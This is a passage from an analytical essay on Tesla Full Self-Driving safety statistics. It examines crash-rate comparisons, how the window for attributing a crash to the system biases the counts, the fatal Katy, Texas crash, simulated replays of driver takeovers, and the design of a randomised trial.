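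More recent figures are similar. IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026) gives Tesla's American averages as 5.5 million miles per major collision with FSD and 2.2 million for manual driving with active safety features. That is 60% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD, before any adjustment for roads. The same article reports Tesla's claim that FSD was 5.2 times as safe as manual driving in five EU countries. FSD had only six collisions there, so allowing for chance alone, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 14. EVWire reports that Tesla's figure fell to 4.1 once the company had more data.

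Motorhead argues that FSD is getting worse and says crashes grew faster than miles. In federal data for January to September 2026, airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance rose from a year earlier by 186% off highways and 160% on them. The share of FSD miles driven off highways also rose, from 36% to 42%. At the 2025 crash rates for each kind of road, that shift alone would raise the overall crash rate by about 7%.

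Another of Tesla's results in *Article 39* looks too good. FSD had 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes, compared with 528 in 106 million manual ones, a 99% lower rate. For all minor collisions on highways, the reduction was 52%. The control group here was better than in the main comparison because it included only owners with the same hardware who had enabled FSD. But drivers may take over when a lane change starts to go wrong, and if Tesla then records the lane change as manual, the collision is attributed to the human.

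### Why control at impact is misleading

A dangerous situation makes a crash more likely. It also makes the driver more likely to grab the wheel, and the system more likely to give up control:

system active at impact ← danger → crash

This is the same graph as for the wipers and rain, with danger as the confounder. A system could hand over control just before every crash and have a perfect record, even though it had driven the car into danger each time.

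In 2022 NHTSA reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit stationary emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact, too late for a driver to do much. A count based on the moment of impact would therefore miss many crashes that Autopilot had helped to cause. Tesla's five-second rule would include these 16 crashes, and the late handovers don't show that Tesla designed the system to avoid blame.

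Counting every crash soon after the system was in use has the opposite problem. In this invented example, 100 crashes happen on trips where the driver used the system at some point:

| What happened | System last active before impact | Crashes | Did the system contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System drove into something | At impact | 10 | Yes |
| System made an error and the driver took over too late | 1 to 5 seconds | 20 | Yes |
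| System made an error and the driver lost control while correcting it | 6 to 30 seconds | 4 | Yes |
| Driver took over for an exit, then made a mistake | 1 to 5 seconds | 2 | No |
| Driver took over for an exit, then made a mistake | 6 to 30 seconds | 16 | No |
| Driver made a mistake much later | More than 30 seconds | 48 | No |

The system contributed to 34 of the 100 crashes. Counting only crashes where the system was active at impact gives 10. Counting those where it was active within five seconds before impact gives 32, although the driver's own mistakes caused two of them. A 30-second window gives 52, and counting every trip gives all 100.

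The five-second window comes closest in this example only because of the numbers used. A longer window includes more of the system's errors but also more unrelated ones, and the best length depends on how long drivers take to recover from a bad handover. Tesla has used different lengths when scoring how safely owners drive. Its *Previous Safety Score Versions* leaves out the first five seconds after a driver disengages the system, and its *Safety Score Beta* leaves out the first three.

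The federal crash-reporting order requires companies to report certain crashes if driver assistance was active within 30 seconds of the crash, whoever was driving at impact. The order is meant to find crashes worth investigating, so including some unrelated ones does little harm. A June 2025 amendment kept the 30-second window but stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle needed towing. Total counts from before and after the change are therefore not comparable, though counts of crashes in which an airbag deployed should be.

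Koopman criticises Tesla for using a five-second window instead of the federal 30 seconds, because drivers can take longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. Tesla says its rule allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control. The 49% reduction in the 2025 figures would disappear if FSD had contributed to about 370 major collisions outside the five-second window, almost as many as the 382 inside it. That seems unlikely, but outsiders can't check it. Koopman says Tesla has much of the relevant information in its federal reports redacted. NHTSA is also investigating why Tesla apparently did not report crashes promptly, according to the Associated Press's *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026).

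### The crash in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 drove straight through a junction in Katy, near Houston, and into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police he had been using FSD.

The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) support part of that account. The driver had engaged FSD but overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), citing court records, reports that he did not brake or try to steer away, and that investigators found no mechanical fault. He said he had "passed out". Tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs.

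Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote that the driver "manually overrode self-driving", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Transport Topics (2026) paraphrased him as saying the system "wasn't engaged", which is a slightly different claim. ABC13 Houston's *Crash victim's family files lawsuit against Tesla, driver* (2026) reports that the victim's family has sued the driver and Tesla, and argues that Tesla was at least partly responsible.

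It is unclear from the public record how Tesla will classify this crash. The court records describe about six seconds in which the driver pressed the pedal to the floor. If Tesla treats FSD as inactive from the moment he first pressed it, the crash could fall just outside Tesla's five-second window. If Tesla still counts an overridden system as active, the crash belongs in the FSD total. Either way, the crash falls within the federal 30-second window.

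The evidence so far suggests that the immediate cause was the accelerator, not a decision by the software, so including the crash would probably overstate FSD's errors. Other factors may also have contributed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and it could still examine whether the driver had become inattentive while using FSD or mistaken one pedal for the other. Tesla lists protection against pedal mistakes among its active safety features, but the preliminary findings don't address whether it responded.

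### Replaying takeovers in simulation

Takeovers also prevent crashes, so Tesla's figures measure the software and its supervisor together. To estimate how the software would do alone, engineers can replay each takeover in simulation:

1. Reconstruct the scene from the car's recordings up to the moment when the driver took over.
2. Let the software continue driving from there.
3. Simulate how other road users would respond, and record whether the car hits anything.

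This estimates P(crash | do(no takeover)) for situations where someone did take over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* applies the method to test cars with human supervisors and reports 47 contacts with other road users or objects. Of these, 18 were real and 29 occurred only in simulation, so counting only real contacts would have missed more than half.

The estimate assumes that the simulated software behaves like the software in the car, and that other road users react realistically, which is hardest to ensure just before a collision. The rate of false alarms must also be low, because most takeovers don't prevent a crash. Suppose drivers take over 1,000 times, and 30 of those takeovers prevent a crash. If the simulation also wrongly predicts a crash in 2% of the other 970, it adds about 19 false crashes and raises the estimate from 30 to 49.

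A replay can't show whether switching FSD on makes driving safer. That requires a comparison with a person who has been driving all along, who might never have reached the same situation or might have noticed the danger earlier. In the Katy crash, a replay without the accelerator input could show whether FSD would have made the turn, but not whether the driver would have pressed the pedal if he had been driving himself.

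### Data that would settle the comparison

Tesla could answer many of its critics with data it probably already has. For each crash and each mile, it could publish the type of road, time of day, weather, hardware and software version, and whether the owner uses FSD. For crashes, it could add how long before impact the system was last active and whether the driver or the system disengaged it. Researchers could then compare the same owners with and without FSD in similar conditions. They could also test how the result changes when they count crashes in which FSD was active within 5, 10 or 30 seconds before impact. Some confounding would remain, because drivers can see difficulties that no database records.

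A randomised trial would remove it. Tesla could offer free use of FSD to a random half of a large group of owners who don't have it, and count every major collision in both halves, whoever was driving. The trial would need no rule about the last few seconds before impact, because each crash would count towards the owner's assigned group.

If owners with the offer used FSD for 30% of their miles, and it halved their crash risk on those miles, their overall crash rate would fall by 15%. At the manual crash rate in *Article 39*, a trial would need about 1.3 billion miles in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Tesla says its American cars cover more than 30 billion miles a year, so about 130,000 cars in each group would be enough for a one-year trial. Deaths are much rarer, so a trial of this size would probably be too small to show whether FSD prevents them.
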